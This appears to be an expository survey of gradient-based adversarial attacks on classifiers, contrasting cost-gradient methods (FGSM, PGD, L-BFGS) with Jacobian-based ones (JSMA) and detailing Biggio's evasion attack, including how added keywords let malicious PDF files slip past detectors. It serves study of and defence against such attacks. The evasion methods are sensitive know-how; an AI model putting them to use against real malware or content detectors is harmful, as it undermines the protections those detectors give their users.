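# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: methods that use the gradient of the training cost and methods that use the input-output Jacobian

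## Training cost, network outputs and their gradients

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an early demonstration in which changes invisible to people led a network to label a vehicle as an ostrich.

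Adversarial examples were known before deep networks made them famous. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. They credit Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues with independently using gradients to search for such inputs in 2013, a step that shaped the later field.

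In many later attacks, the attacker picks a number that the network computes, works out how it would respond to a small change in each pixel, and then changes the pixels in whatever direction helps. The number may be the cost that training minimised, or it may come from the network's outputs. Several authors treat this choice as separating attacks into two families. How different the families are depends on how the two derivatives are related, which a few lines of algebra can show.

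### From pixels to a label

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, x = (x_1, ..., x_M), one for each pixel (or three, for red, green and blue), with values usually between 0 and 1. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that served as the test bed for much early work, has 28 × 28 = 784 of them. For each of K classes the network computes a raw score, the logit z_k, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

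p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K)]

The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the label. It also depends only on the differences between them, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 5 keeps the label the same but moves the largest probability towards 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that two classifiers can therefore assign the same label to every image and still give an attacker very different gradients.

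The label changes when a margin, which is the logit of the current class minus the logit of a rival, falls below zero. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) call the margin between the top two classes the "logit gap" and describe it as the distance that an attacker has to push the outputs.

Training a classifier means minimising a single number, and the standard choice is the cross-entropy. For an image of true class y, it is L = −log p_y, where log is the natural logarithm. L is zero when the network assigns all the probability to the correct class, and it grows without bound as p_y approaches zero. During training, software differentiates L with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce L. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, differentiate L with respect to the pixels,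 and adjust the image to increase L.

A classifier small enough to check by hand makes these quantities concrete. It has four pixels, three classes and no hidden layers. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, with no added constant, and the weights are:

- class A: (4, 0, 2, 0)
- class B: (0, 4, 0, 0)
- class C: (1, −1, 0, 2)

The uniformly grey image x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has true class A. Its logits are z_A = 2 + 1 = 3, z_B = 2 and z_C = 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1, so the classifier labels it correctly. The softmax probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the training cost is −log 0.665, or about 0.408. The margin of A is 1 over B and 2 over C.

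### Perturbation size, goals and access

An attacker who can change an image without limit can obtain any label, so the problem only makes sense if the size of the change is limited. Three measures of size are common. L0 is the number of pixels changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), and L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. Croce and Hein formally define an attack as successful if the top class is no longer the true one, the change stays within a bound ε, and every pixel of the altered image stays within its permitted range.

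Two perturbations can be about the same size by one measure and very different by another. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives the L2 size of changing n pixels by an amount a each as √n times |a|. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 has an L2 size of 28 × 0.1 = 2.8, and flipping just 8 pixels from black to white has nearly the same size, √8 ≈ 2.83. But the first change is 98 times larger by L0, and the second is ten times larger by L-infinity. A defence that keeps attackers beyond a certain L2 distance may therefore do little against someone willing to change a few pixels completely.

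An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, which is harder to get. Papernot and colleagues divide the goals more finely. The weakest goal in their list is only to lower the classifier's confidence. They also distinguish between creating an image from scratch that receives a chosen label and altering an existing image until it receives that label. They call the second goal source/target misclassification, and it is what most later authors mean by a targeted attack.

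Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. They would call someone who has the model but not its data a gray-box attacker. To differentiate through the network, an attacker needs the architecture and weights but not the training data, and "white-box" commonly means only this level of access.

Real attackers seldom seem to work this way. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred their images, without any optimisation. The main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system and its defences against the worst case.

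### The cost gradient and the Jacobian

The cost gradient, ∇L, is the list of derivatives of the training cost with respect to the pixels, one number per pixel. For the four-pixel example it is

∇L = (−1.249, 0.889, −0.670, 0.180).

The second entry means that brightening pixel 2 by 0.01 should raise the cost by about 0.0089. Recomputing the cost gives a rise of 0.0091. The difference comes from the curvature of L and grows with the size of the step. An attacker who wants to raise the cost would brighten pixels 2 and 4 and darken pixels 1 and 3.

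The input-output Jacobian is a table with one row per class and one column per pixel. The entry in row k and column i is the derivative of output k with respect to pixel i, so each row is the gradient of one output. Papernot and colleagues call this table the forward derivative, and their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses it to pick a few pixels to change by a large amount. In the four-pixel example, the Jacobian of the logits has the three weight vectors as its rows.

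A network's "output" can mean its logits or its probabilities, which have different Jacobians, and the literature does not use the word consistently. Papernot and colleagues define the output as a vector of probabilities, but in their experiments they took derivatives at the layer before the softmax, because they found that the softmax produced extreme derivative values and worse results. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly describes JSMA as using the Jacobian of the logits. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), agrees about the original method and adds that Carlini and Wagner used a modified version based on the softmax output. In *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) use the same symbol for probabilities in their definitions and for logits in a proof a page later. The distinction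 matters because each row of the probability Jacobian combines rows of the logit Jacobian, as the algebra below shows.

### Counting backward passes

Backpropagation starts from a single number at the end of the network and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the pixels. One such run, called a backward pass, gives the derivative of that number with respect to every pixel. The result is the cost gradient if the number is L, and row C of the Jacobian if it is the logit of class C. The cost gradient therefore takes one backward pass, while a full Jacobian over K classes takes K, which is ten for handwritten digits and a thousand for the standard version of ImageNet, a photograph collection. Iterative attacks repeat this computation at every step. Croce and Hein's cost-based attack, for instance, needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration, and they count it as the fastest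 attack in their collection for that reason.

Papernot and colleagues computed their table in the opposite direction, from the pixels to the outputs, hence the name forward derivative. Write h_k for the activations of layer k, W_k and b_k for its weights and biases, and f for its activation function. Then

∂h_k/∂x = f′(W_k h_(k−1) + b_k) · W_k · ∂h_(k−1)/∂x,

where the factor f′ multiplies each row by the slope of the corresponding neuron's activation. They begin at the first hidden layer, feed each result into the next formula, and arrive at the output with the complete Jacobian. Backpropagation multiplies the same matrices from the other end and arrives at the same table. Only the labour differs. Going forwards means carrying one column for every pixel (784 for a digit), going backwards one row for every class (10), and image classifiers nearly always have far more pixels than classes.

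Later papers treat the Jacobian as JSMA's main weakness. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) argues that the full Jacobian requires so much computation that the attack is impractical on inputs the size of ImageNet's. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* says the Jacobian makes JSMA generally slower than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the training cost. In Papernot and colleagues' implementation, however, the step that took the most computation was using the finished Jacobian to rank pixels, and the whole attack took under a second per MNIST image.

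Any weighted sum of outputs is a single number, so its gradient takes only one backward pass. An attacker who has already chosen the logit of C minus the logit of A as the objective can differentiate that difference directly, without computing the full Jacobian. JSMA compares the target's row with the sum of all the other rows, so two passes would supply everything it uses, whatever the number of classes. An attacker needs K passes only to examine every row separately before deciding what to do.

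### Who draws the division

The division between attacks that use the cost gradient and attacks that use the Jacobian goes back to Papernot and colleagues, who say that they differentiate "the network directly, rather than on its cost function". There they are comparing their method with ordinary training, but in their review of earlier work they draw a similar contrast between attacks. Previous attackers had posed an optimisation problem on the cost function, while Papernot and colleagues mapped how each pixel affects each output. They also call forward-derivative methods "much more powerful" than the earlier use of gradient descent, but they support this claim only by argument, since their experiments measure only their own attack.

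Other papers repeat the contrast. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) presents the forward derivative as a different approach from FGSM, one that produces smaller perturbations but takes more computation. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, write that FGSM follows the sign of the cost function's gradient, while JSMA uses gradients of the learned function. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, write that an attacker can use the gradients of the loss function, as in FGSM, or those of the model's output, as in JSMA. Liu and colleagues tested their defence on "two widely adopted gradient-based attacks and one Jacobian-based attack". The first two are FGSM and its iterated relative, projected gradient descent (PGD), and the third is JSMA. The wording is a little odd, because every row of a Jacobian is a gradient.

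The support from these papers is weaker than their number suggests. They all illustrate the output side with the same attack, and most draw the contrast only in a sentence or two of background. Their reasons for preferring one side can also have little to do with what is differentiated. Clements and Lao, who wanted to tamper with neurons on a chip rather than pixels, started from JSMA because it keeps the number of altered elements (the L0 size) low.

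Wu and colleagues go further and treat the two derivatives as interchangeable. Their data consist of features and links that are either 0 or 1, so the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of changing a value from one to the other. In their example, the function that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise has a computed slope of 0 at 0, yet going from 0 to 1 raises its value by 1. They observe that the Jacobian and the loss gradient share this weakness, and they correct both by averaging derivatives along the path between the two values.

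Other classifications don't separate attacks that use the cost gradient from attacks that use the Jacobian. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a software library of attacks, group FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool together as gradient-based attacks. Their other categories are attacks that use only the scores and attacks that use only the final label. They define a gradient-based attack as one that linearises the loss. This fits the group loosely, because DeepFool instead treats the classifier as locally linear and steps to the nearest class boundary.

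NIST's taxonomy does not use the division either. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their pages on white-box attacks against deployed classifiers describe FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack without grouping them by derivative or mentioning JSMA. The missing distinction makes their account of the 2013 attacks of Szegedy and Biggio confusing. They introduce both as methods that compute gradients of the model's loss function, but in the next paragraph they describe Biggio's objective as minimising the classifier's discriminant function, which is an output.

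### How the cost gradient follows from the Jacobian

Both derivatives come from the same network, and the chain rule ties them together. Start from L = −log p_y. The derivative of log u is 1/u times the derivative of u, so

∇L = −∇p_y / p_y.

The cost gradient is the true class's row of the probability Jacobian with its sign reversed, divided by the true class's probability, so it points in the opposite direction to that row. Gradient ascent on the training cost and gradient descent on the true class's probability therefore change the pixels in the same proportions, and they produce the same image if both take steps of the same fixed length.

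The identity also shows that cost-based attacks require no more knowledge of the network than Jacobian-based attacks, since anyone who can compute p_y can also compute the cost, −log p_y. Papernot and colleagues, however, associate cost-based attacks with an adversary who has the training tools as well as the architecture, and they count it as a merit of their own method that it needs only the architecture and weights.

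A second identity breaks the cost gradient down by logits. Writing out the softmax gives L = −z_y + log[exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K)]. The derivative of the logarithm is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities, so ∇L = Σ_k p_k ∇z_k − ∇z_y. Because the probabilities sum to 1, ∇z_y equals Σ_k p_k ∇z_y and can move inside the sum. The term for k = y then cancels, which leaves

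∇L = Σ_(k≠y) p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y).

Croce and Hein give the same formula with the terms arranged differently. Each bracketed term is the direction that most quickly reduces the margin between the true class and one other class. The cost gradient is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the other class's current probability.

In the four-pixel example the bracket for B is (−4, 4, −2, 0) and the bracket for C is (−3, −1, −2, 2). Multiplying the first by 0.245 and the second by 0.090 and adding gives (−1.249, 0.889, −0.670, 0.180), up to rounding, as it should. All the derivatives at the grey image are these:

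| Derivative of | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit z_A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| logit z_B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| logit z_C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| probability p_A | 0.831 | −0.591 | 0.445 | −0.120 |
| probability p_B | −0.673 | 0.761 | −0.326 | −0.044 |
| probability p_C | −0.158 | −0.170 | −0.120 | 0.164 |
| training cost L | −1.249 | 0.889 | −0.670 | 0.180 |

Dividing the p_A row by −0.665 gives the last line. The three probability rows sum to zero in every column, apart from rounding, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The logit rows need not sum to zero. The softmax makes each probability depend on all the logits, so brightening pixel 4, for example, lowers the probability of A by raising the logit of C, even though it has no effect on the logit of A. In a deep network, even the logit rows change from image to image, so an attacker who takes several steps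 has to recompute them at each step.

The cost gradient is therefore one particular combination of Jacobian rows, whose weights are the current probabilities of the wrong classes. The attacker can't choose these weights. When p_y is very close to 1, they are all close to 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes, a condition called saturation. An attacker who has the Jacobian can choose other weights. For example, if the target label is C, following the bracket for C means darkening pixel 2, while following the cost gradient means brightening it, because a brighter pixel 2 favors B, the more probable wrong class.

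However, an attack can also use the training cost to target a chosen class. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* describes the usual way to do this with FGSM, which is to replace the true class in the cost with the desired class and step downhill. With C as the desired class, the downhill direction is (−1.751, −1.889, −1.330, 1.820), which also darkens pixel 2. Repeating this for every class produces K cost gradients. By the identity ∇L = −∇p_y / p_y, each is a row of the probability Jacobian multiplied by a known factor. Computing these gradients takes the same number of backward passes as computing the Jacobian.

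The remaining advantage of using the Jacobian is that the attacker can set the weights, which helps only if they are set well. Label C requires a logit above those of both A and B. The downhill direction of the cost for C puts a weight of 0.665 on overtaking A and 0.245 on overtaking B, and a straight line along it reaches label C at an L2 distance of 0.51. An attacker who puts all the weight on overtaking A moves along (−3, −1, −2, 2), passes through a stretch where the label is B, and reaches C only at 0.71. The best weights here are in the proportion nine to one and reduce the distance to 0.48. Compared with following the training cost, the best weights shorten the distance by about 7 per cent, while putting all the weight on A lengthens it by nearly 40 per cent.

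With two classes, the sum over rival classes has a single term, so the cost gradient is parallel to the gradient of the margin. Papernot and colleagues introduce the forward derivative with a toy network that has two inputs and one output and is trained to compute the logical AND. Any cost is a function of that one output, so the cost gradient is a multiple of the forward derivative at every point. The cost gradient can differ in direction from these output gradients, beyond a change of sign, only when a classifier has three or more classes.

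## The evasion attack of Biggio et al. (2013)

Biggio and colleagues designed their 2013 attack for this case, a classifier with two classes. It grew out of a failed attempt by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov to fool their own detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attempt got only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files past a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that scores a sample by its similarity to selected training examples. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected the detector. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field that shares authors with the 2013 attack, attributes the failure to their method, which could fool linear classifiers but was too crude for nonlinear ones. To fool a nonlinear classifier, an attacker can use the gradient of the classification function to find which features to change. *Evasion attacks against machine learning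 at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) turned this idea into an algorithm. Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote the paper and later used the attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

### The detector and the attacker

The detector scores each sample x with a discriminant function g(x) and labels it legitimate (−1) if the score is below zero and malicious (+1) otherwise. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and may move it a distance of at most d_max. The distance measure depends on the application. For spam, it could be the number of altered words, because too many changes would destroy the spammer's intended message.

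The attacker makes g as low as possible within that limit. Pushing g just below zero would change the label, but the defender could undo this by adjusting the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who wants the detector to be wrong with high confidence. In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues looked instead for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.

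Biggio and colleagues consider two levels of attacker knowledge. With perfect knowledge, the attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model (white-box access). With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, labels them by querying the target if it accepts queries, and trains a substitute classifier. The attacker then runs the attack on the substitute's score, hoping that the result also fools the target.

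### Descending the score

Simply descending g can go wrong. The path may lead into a region where the classifier had no training data, so that nothing in training determined the value of g there. If g is flat and positive in that region, the attack gets stuck without evading the detector. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term, which rewards samples for being close to known legitimate ones:

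F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ_i exp(−d(x, x_i)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples x_i, and d is the distance. Each exponential is largest when x equals x_i, and h sets how quickly it decays as x moves away. The weight λ controls how strongly this density term, which Biggio et al. call the mimicry component, influences the attack. With λ = 0, the attack performs gradient descent on g alone.

Algorithm 1 of the paper then works as follows:

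1. Compute the gradient of F at the current sample and rescale it to length 1.
2. Move the sample a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
3. If the sample is now further than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until F hardly changes.

The printed stopping rule is slightly wrong. It ends the search once F(new) − F(old) is less than a small positive number, which is true after any step that lowers F. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) presents a general version of the algorithm that uses the absolute value of the change instead, which is presumably what Biggio and colleagues meant. Projected gradient descent later alternated steps and projections in the same way, using the training cost.

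Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, point out that the density term can steer the search away from samples that would evade the detector but lie far from any legitimate data. This drawback matters most when d_max is small.

The four-pixel example becomes a two-class detector if we drop class C and treat A as malicious and B as legitimate. The score is g = z_A − z_B, with weights (4, −4, 2, 0), and the grey image has g = 1. The gradient has length 6, so each step of t = 0.1 lowers the score by 0.6. With λ = 0, the first three steps lower the score to 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8, and the label changes at the second step. If d_max is an L2 distance of 0.3, a fourth step would exceed it, and the projection would return the image to (0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.5). An attacker who only wanted to change the label could have stopped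 at a distance of 0.167.

### The gradient for three kinds of classifier

For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b and the gradient is the weight vector w, whatever the sample.

An SVM has the score g(x) = Σ_i α_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b. Here the x_i are training samples with labels y_i, the α_i are learned weights that are never negative, and the kernel k measures similarity. The gradient is Σ_i α_i y_i ∇k(x, x_i), so the attack works for any kernel with a computable derivative. The common radial basis function (RBF) kernel is k = exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), which gives

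∇k = −2γ k(x, x_i) (x − x_i).

Descending g therefore pushes the sample away from malicious training samples and towards legitimate ones, and nearby training samples usually have the most influence. If the sample is far from all of them, every k is almost zero, and so is the gradient.

The neural network in the paper has one hidden layer of m neurons with outputs δ_1, ..., δ_m. Both the hidden neurons and the final output use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. If v_ki is the weight from input i to hidden neuron k, and w_k is the weight from that neuron to the output, the chain rule gives

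∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) Σ_k w_k δ_k(1 − δ_k) v_ki.

Here g is a probability and can't be negative, so the threshold has to be a value such as 0.5 instead of zero. This doesn't change the gradient. The factor g(1 − g) is a bigger concern because it falls from 0.25 at g = 0.5 to about 0.001 at g = 0.999. The factors δ_k(1 − δ_k) shrink in the same way when hidden neurons saturate.

### Turning a 3 into a 7

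In the first experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s, then attacked a correctly classified 3 with perfect knowledge of the classifier. They measured distance by adding up the absolute changes to all the pixels, and allowed a total of 5,000 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255. That is enough to turn 19 pixels from black to white, or to shift all 784 by about 6 levels each. Each iteration changed the image by 10 levels in total, so the attack reached the limit after 500 iterations.

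With λ = 0 the score fell quickly and the SVM reliably labelled the image a 7, although it barely looked like one. With λ = 10 the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The density term wasn't needed to fool this classifier and made the change more visible, so an attacker who wants people to still see a 3 would leave it out.

### Malware in PDF files

The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from a collection called Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues split them at random into training and test sets of 500 each, and averaged the results over five such splits. The features were the number of times each of about 100 keywords occurred in the file, capped at 100. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. The maximum number of keywords the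 attacker could add, d_max, ranged from 0 to 50.

Biggio et al. set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless files, and measured the share of malicious files it missed. For the limited-knowledge attacks, they trained substitutes on only 100 samples labelled by the target. They present the results mainly as curves, so few exact rates are available.

The linear SVM nearly always missed the malicious file after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most useful keyword, usually /Linearized, until that keyword's count reached its cap. The SVM with an RBF kernel was harder to evade. Limited knowledge lowered the attacker's success only slightly, which suggests that keeping a detector's weights secret offers little protection.

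The neural networks seemed much more robust than either kind of SVM because the attack often failed to find versions of the malicious files that they would classify as legitimate, though such versions existed. Biggio and colleagues explain that g is almost flat far from the decision boundary, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few iterations. A small gradient doesn't by itself shorten the steps, since the algorithm rescales every gradient to length 1. The more likely cause is the stopping rule, which ends the search when F hardly changes. With λ set to 500, the density term supplied a direction where g was almost flat, and the attack succeeded far more often against the same networks.

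The density term made attacks on the linear SVM less successful because the path to the boundary became less direct. The term clearly helped attacks on an RBF SVM when the attacker had perfect knowledge, but Biggio and colleagues report in their 2014 chapter that it gave no significant gain under limited knowledge.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied the flat regions of RBF SVMs more closely. They trained two SVMs on the same toy data, one with γ = 100 and one with γ = 10,000, and both classified every test point correctly. Starting from the same two points, gradient descent reached the boundary of the first SVM, but on the second it either took many more steps or moved away from the boundary. On handwritten digits and spam, they found an abrupt transition where a small decrease in γ made the attack succeed much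 more often. They recommend a large γ as a defence. The PDF results are a reason for caution, because a better-guided search may still evade a detector that defeats plain descent.

### A score or a cost?

The attack differentiates g, an output of the classifier, and its objective does not include the training cost. It therefore belongs with the methods that use output gradients rather than cost gradients, although later authors have placed it in both groups.

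Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, treat Biggio's attack as cost-based. They first say, correctly, that it minimises the classifier's output, but then describe each step as following the gradient of a loss. Their framework assigns a loss to every attack it covers, even JSMA, the standard example of a Jacobian-based attack. They also allow that this loss may differ from the one used in training. Their description is therefore weak evidence that they saw Biggio's attack as part of a separate cost-gradient family. NIST's taxonomy, as already noted, describes the attack both ways in neighbouring paragraphs.

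*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) treats Biggio's attack as based on the classifier's output. It describes the attack as optimising the discriminant function, and describes FGSM and the attack of Szegedy and colleagues in terms of a loss. *Adversarial Patterns* (2022), a paper on Android malware, also names the discriminant function but introduces FGSM as a similar approach. Han and Rubinstein describe Biggio's attack as optimising the classifier's scores, but they make the opposite mistake with FGSM, citing it as a method that applies gradient descent directly to the score.

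Members of Biggio's group have used both descriptions. *Wild Patterns* refers to the gradient of the classification function. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* describes the attacker as maximising a loss and cites the 2013 paper for it, but that loss, −y g(x), is only the score with a sign attached.

With two classes it often makes no difference which description is right. Suppose the classifier was trained with the logistic cost, L = log[1 + exp(−y g)], which is the cross-entropy for two classes. Then

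∇L = −y ∇g / [1 + exp(y g)].

The denominator is positive, so the cost gradient is a negative multiple of y∇g. For a malicious sample, y = 1, so the direction that raises the cost fastest is also the one that lowers the score fastest. In the two-class version of the four-pixel example, the cost gradient at the grey image is −0.269 × (4, −4, 2, 0). Rescaled to length 1, it gives the same step as before.

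The equivalence has limits even with two classes. If λ is above zero, replacing g with L changes the balance between the score and the density term, which can change the attack's path. The SVM is a more serious exception because it trains on the hinge cost, max(0, 1 − y g), which is zero whenever y g is above 1. At a confidently detected sample, the gradient of this cost is therefore zero, while the gradient of g usually is not. Calling the attack a cost-gradient method is thus misleading for the SVMs that Biggio and colleagues attacked, though it is harmless for logistic regression.

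### Three or more classes

The equivalence ends with a third class, because the cost gradient then mixes the directions of several margins. *Wild Patterns* extends the attack to many classes by maximising the score of the closest rival minus the score of the true class. An attacker who wants a particular label maximises that label's score minus the highest of the others. With class C restored, the four-pixel example has at least three plausible directions for an untargeted attack. The distances are along a straight line from the grey image to the first wrong label:

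| Quantity the attacker follows | Direction | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| margin z_A − z_B, downwards | (−4, 4, −2, 0) | 0.167 |
| training cost L, upwards | (−1.249, 0.889, −0.670, 0.180) | 0.170 |
| logit z_A, downwards | (−4, 0, −2, 0) | 0.224 |

The cost gradient does almost as well as the margin because B is by far the more probable wrong class. Lowering only the true class's logit requires a perturbation a third longer, because it leaves pixel 2 unchanged, and changing that pixel would raise B's logit.

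Lowering one score can also fail to change the predicted class. Han and Rubinstein show that on RBF SVMs with a separate score for each class, the two highest scores can fall together without changing order. They argue that minimizing the difference between the scores can fail too, because the difference can keep shrinking without reaching zero. They instead propose descending the ratio of the current class's score to the rival's, which they report is more effective than ordinary gradient descent when there are several classes.

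## The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used the gradient of the classifier's score, while *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) used the gradient of the training cost. FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD also use the gradient of the training cost. They differ from the attack of Szegedy and colleagues mainly in how they use that gradient to change the pixels.

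### The L-BFGS attack

Given an image x and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues want the shortest change r, measured by L2, for which the classifier assigns l to x + r and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The label itself gives no gradient to follow, because it stays constant until it suddenly jumps. They therefore replace the condition on the label with the training cost for that label, L(x, l) = −log p_l, and solve

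minimise c|r| + L(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalizes the size of the change r. If c is very large, the best choice is r = 0 and the label doesn't change, while a very small c lets the search reach label l with a larger change than necessary. The attacker therefore wants the largest c that still produces label l. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c, which is backwards for their formula. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) avoids this problem by describing a search for the constant that gives the closest adversarial example.

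For each trial value of c, an optimiser called L-BFGS minimises the objective. It estimates the objective's curvature from successive gradients, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The method would find the exact answer if the cost were convex in the pixels, but in a deep network it isn't, so the result is an approximation.

Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes were enough to cause errors, measuring distortion as the root mean square change per pixel. For two MNIST networks with two hidden layers, average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, or less than two grey levels out of 255.

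### One step with the signs of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this search with a formula. They approximate the training cost near the image by a linear function,

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + r · ∇L,

and ask which r raises it most if no pixel may change by more than ε. Write g_i for the i-th entry of ∇L. The product r · ∇L is a sum of terms r_i g_i, one per pixel, and an L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. No term can exceed ε|g_i|, and it reaches that value when r_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The best image is therefore

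x + ε sign(∇L).

This method, FGSM, takes one backward pass and uses only the signs of the gradient, so a pixel with a derivative of 0.001 changes as much as one with a derivative of 10. The linear approximation predicts that the cost will rise by ε times the sum of the |g_i|.

In the four-pixel example the cost gradient is (−1.249, 0.889, −0.670, 0.180), and its signs are (−, +, −, +). A step of size ε changes the logits to z_A = 3 − 6ε, z_B = 2 + 4ε and z_C = 1. The logit of C stays the same because the changes to pixels 1, 2 and 4 cancel. At ε = 0.10, A and B are tied at 2.4. At ε = 0.12 the logits are (2.28, 2.48, 1.00) and the classifier labels the image B. The cost rises by 0.51, while the linear approximation predicts only 0.36. The attack works despite this error because it only needs the signs of the gradient to be right.

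Using sign steps to lower the probability of A produces the same image as FGSM, because the gradient of that probability is a negative multiple of the cost gradient. The gradients of other outputs can have different signs. Lowering the logit of A by sign steps leaves pixels 2 and 4 unchanged and needs ε = 0.167 to reach the tie. Lowering the margin of A over B leaves only pixel 4 unchanged and reaches the tie at ε = 0.10, as FGSM does.

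### Steps for other norms

FGSM uses the signs of the gradient because it limits the L-infinity norm of the change. Under an L2 limit, the linear approximation rises fastest along the gradient itself, so the best change is r = ε∇L/‖∇L‖, where ‖∇L‖ is the gradient's Euclidean length. Under an L1 limit, which bounds the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker should put the entire change on the pixel with the largest |g_i|, since each unit of change there raises the approximation most. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) adds that if several pixels tie for the largest |g_i|, the attacker can divide the change among them in any proportion.

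*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives one formula that covers all three cases. It gives the best change under any Lp limit, using the dual exponent q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Each r_i has the same sign as g_i and a magnitude proportional to |g_i|^(q−1). For L-infinity, q is 1, so the exponent is 0 and only the signs of the gradient matter. For L2, q is 2, so the change is proportional to the gradient. As p approaches 1, q grows without limit and the change concentrates on the entry where the gradient is largest in magnitude.

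For the four-pixel example, the table gives the size of each change at the point where A and B tie:

| Limit on | Direction of the step | L1 size | L2 size | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| L2 | (−0.742, 0.528, −0.398, 0.107) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| L1 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each of the three steps is the smallest by its own measure of size. All three use the same cost gradient, but one changes every pixel by the same amount and another changes only one pixel.

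The derivation doesn't depend on L being the training cost, so it works for any differentiable quantity. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) obtains the same three shapes from the true class's row of the Jacobian. The norm determines the shape of the step, and the differentiated quantity supplies the numbers that go into it. Whether an attack changes a few pixels by a lot or the whole image faintly therefore doesn't indicate whether it used the cost gradient or the Jacobian.

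The names of some variants obscure this. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists a "Fast Gradient L2" method, which divides the gradient by its L2 length, and a "Fast Gradient L-infinity" method, which divides it by its largest entry. Both move along the gradient, so despite its name the second doesn't take the best step under an L-infinity limit, which is the step FGSM takes.

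### Are networks too linear?

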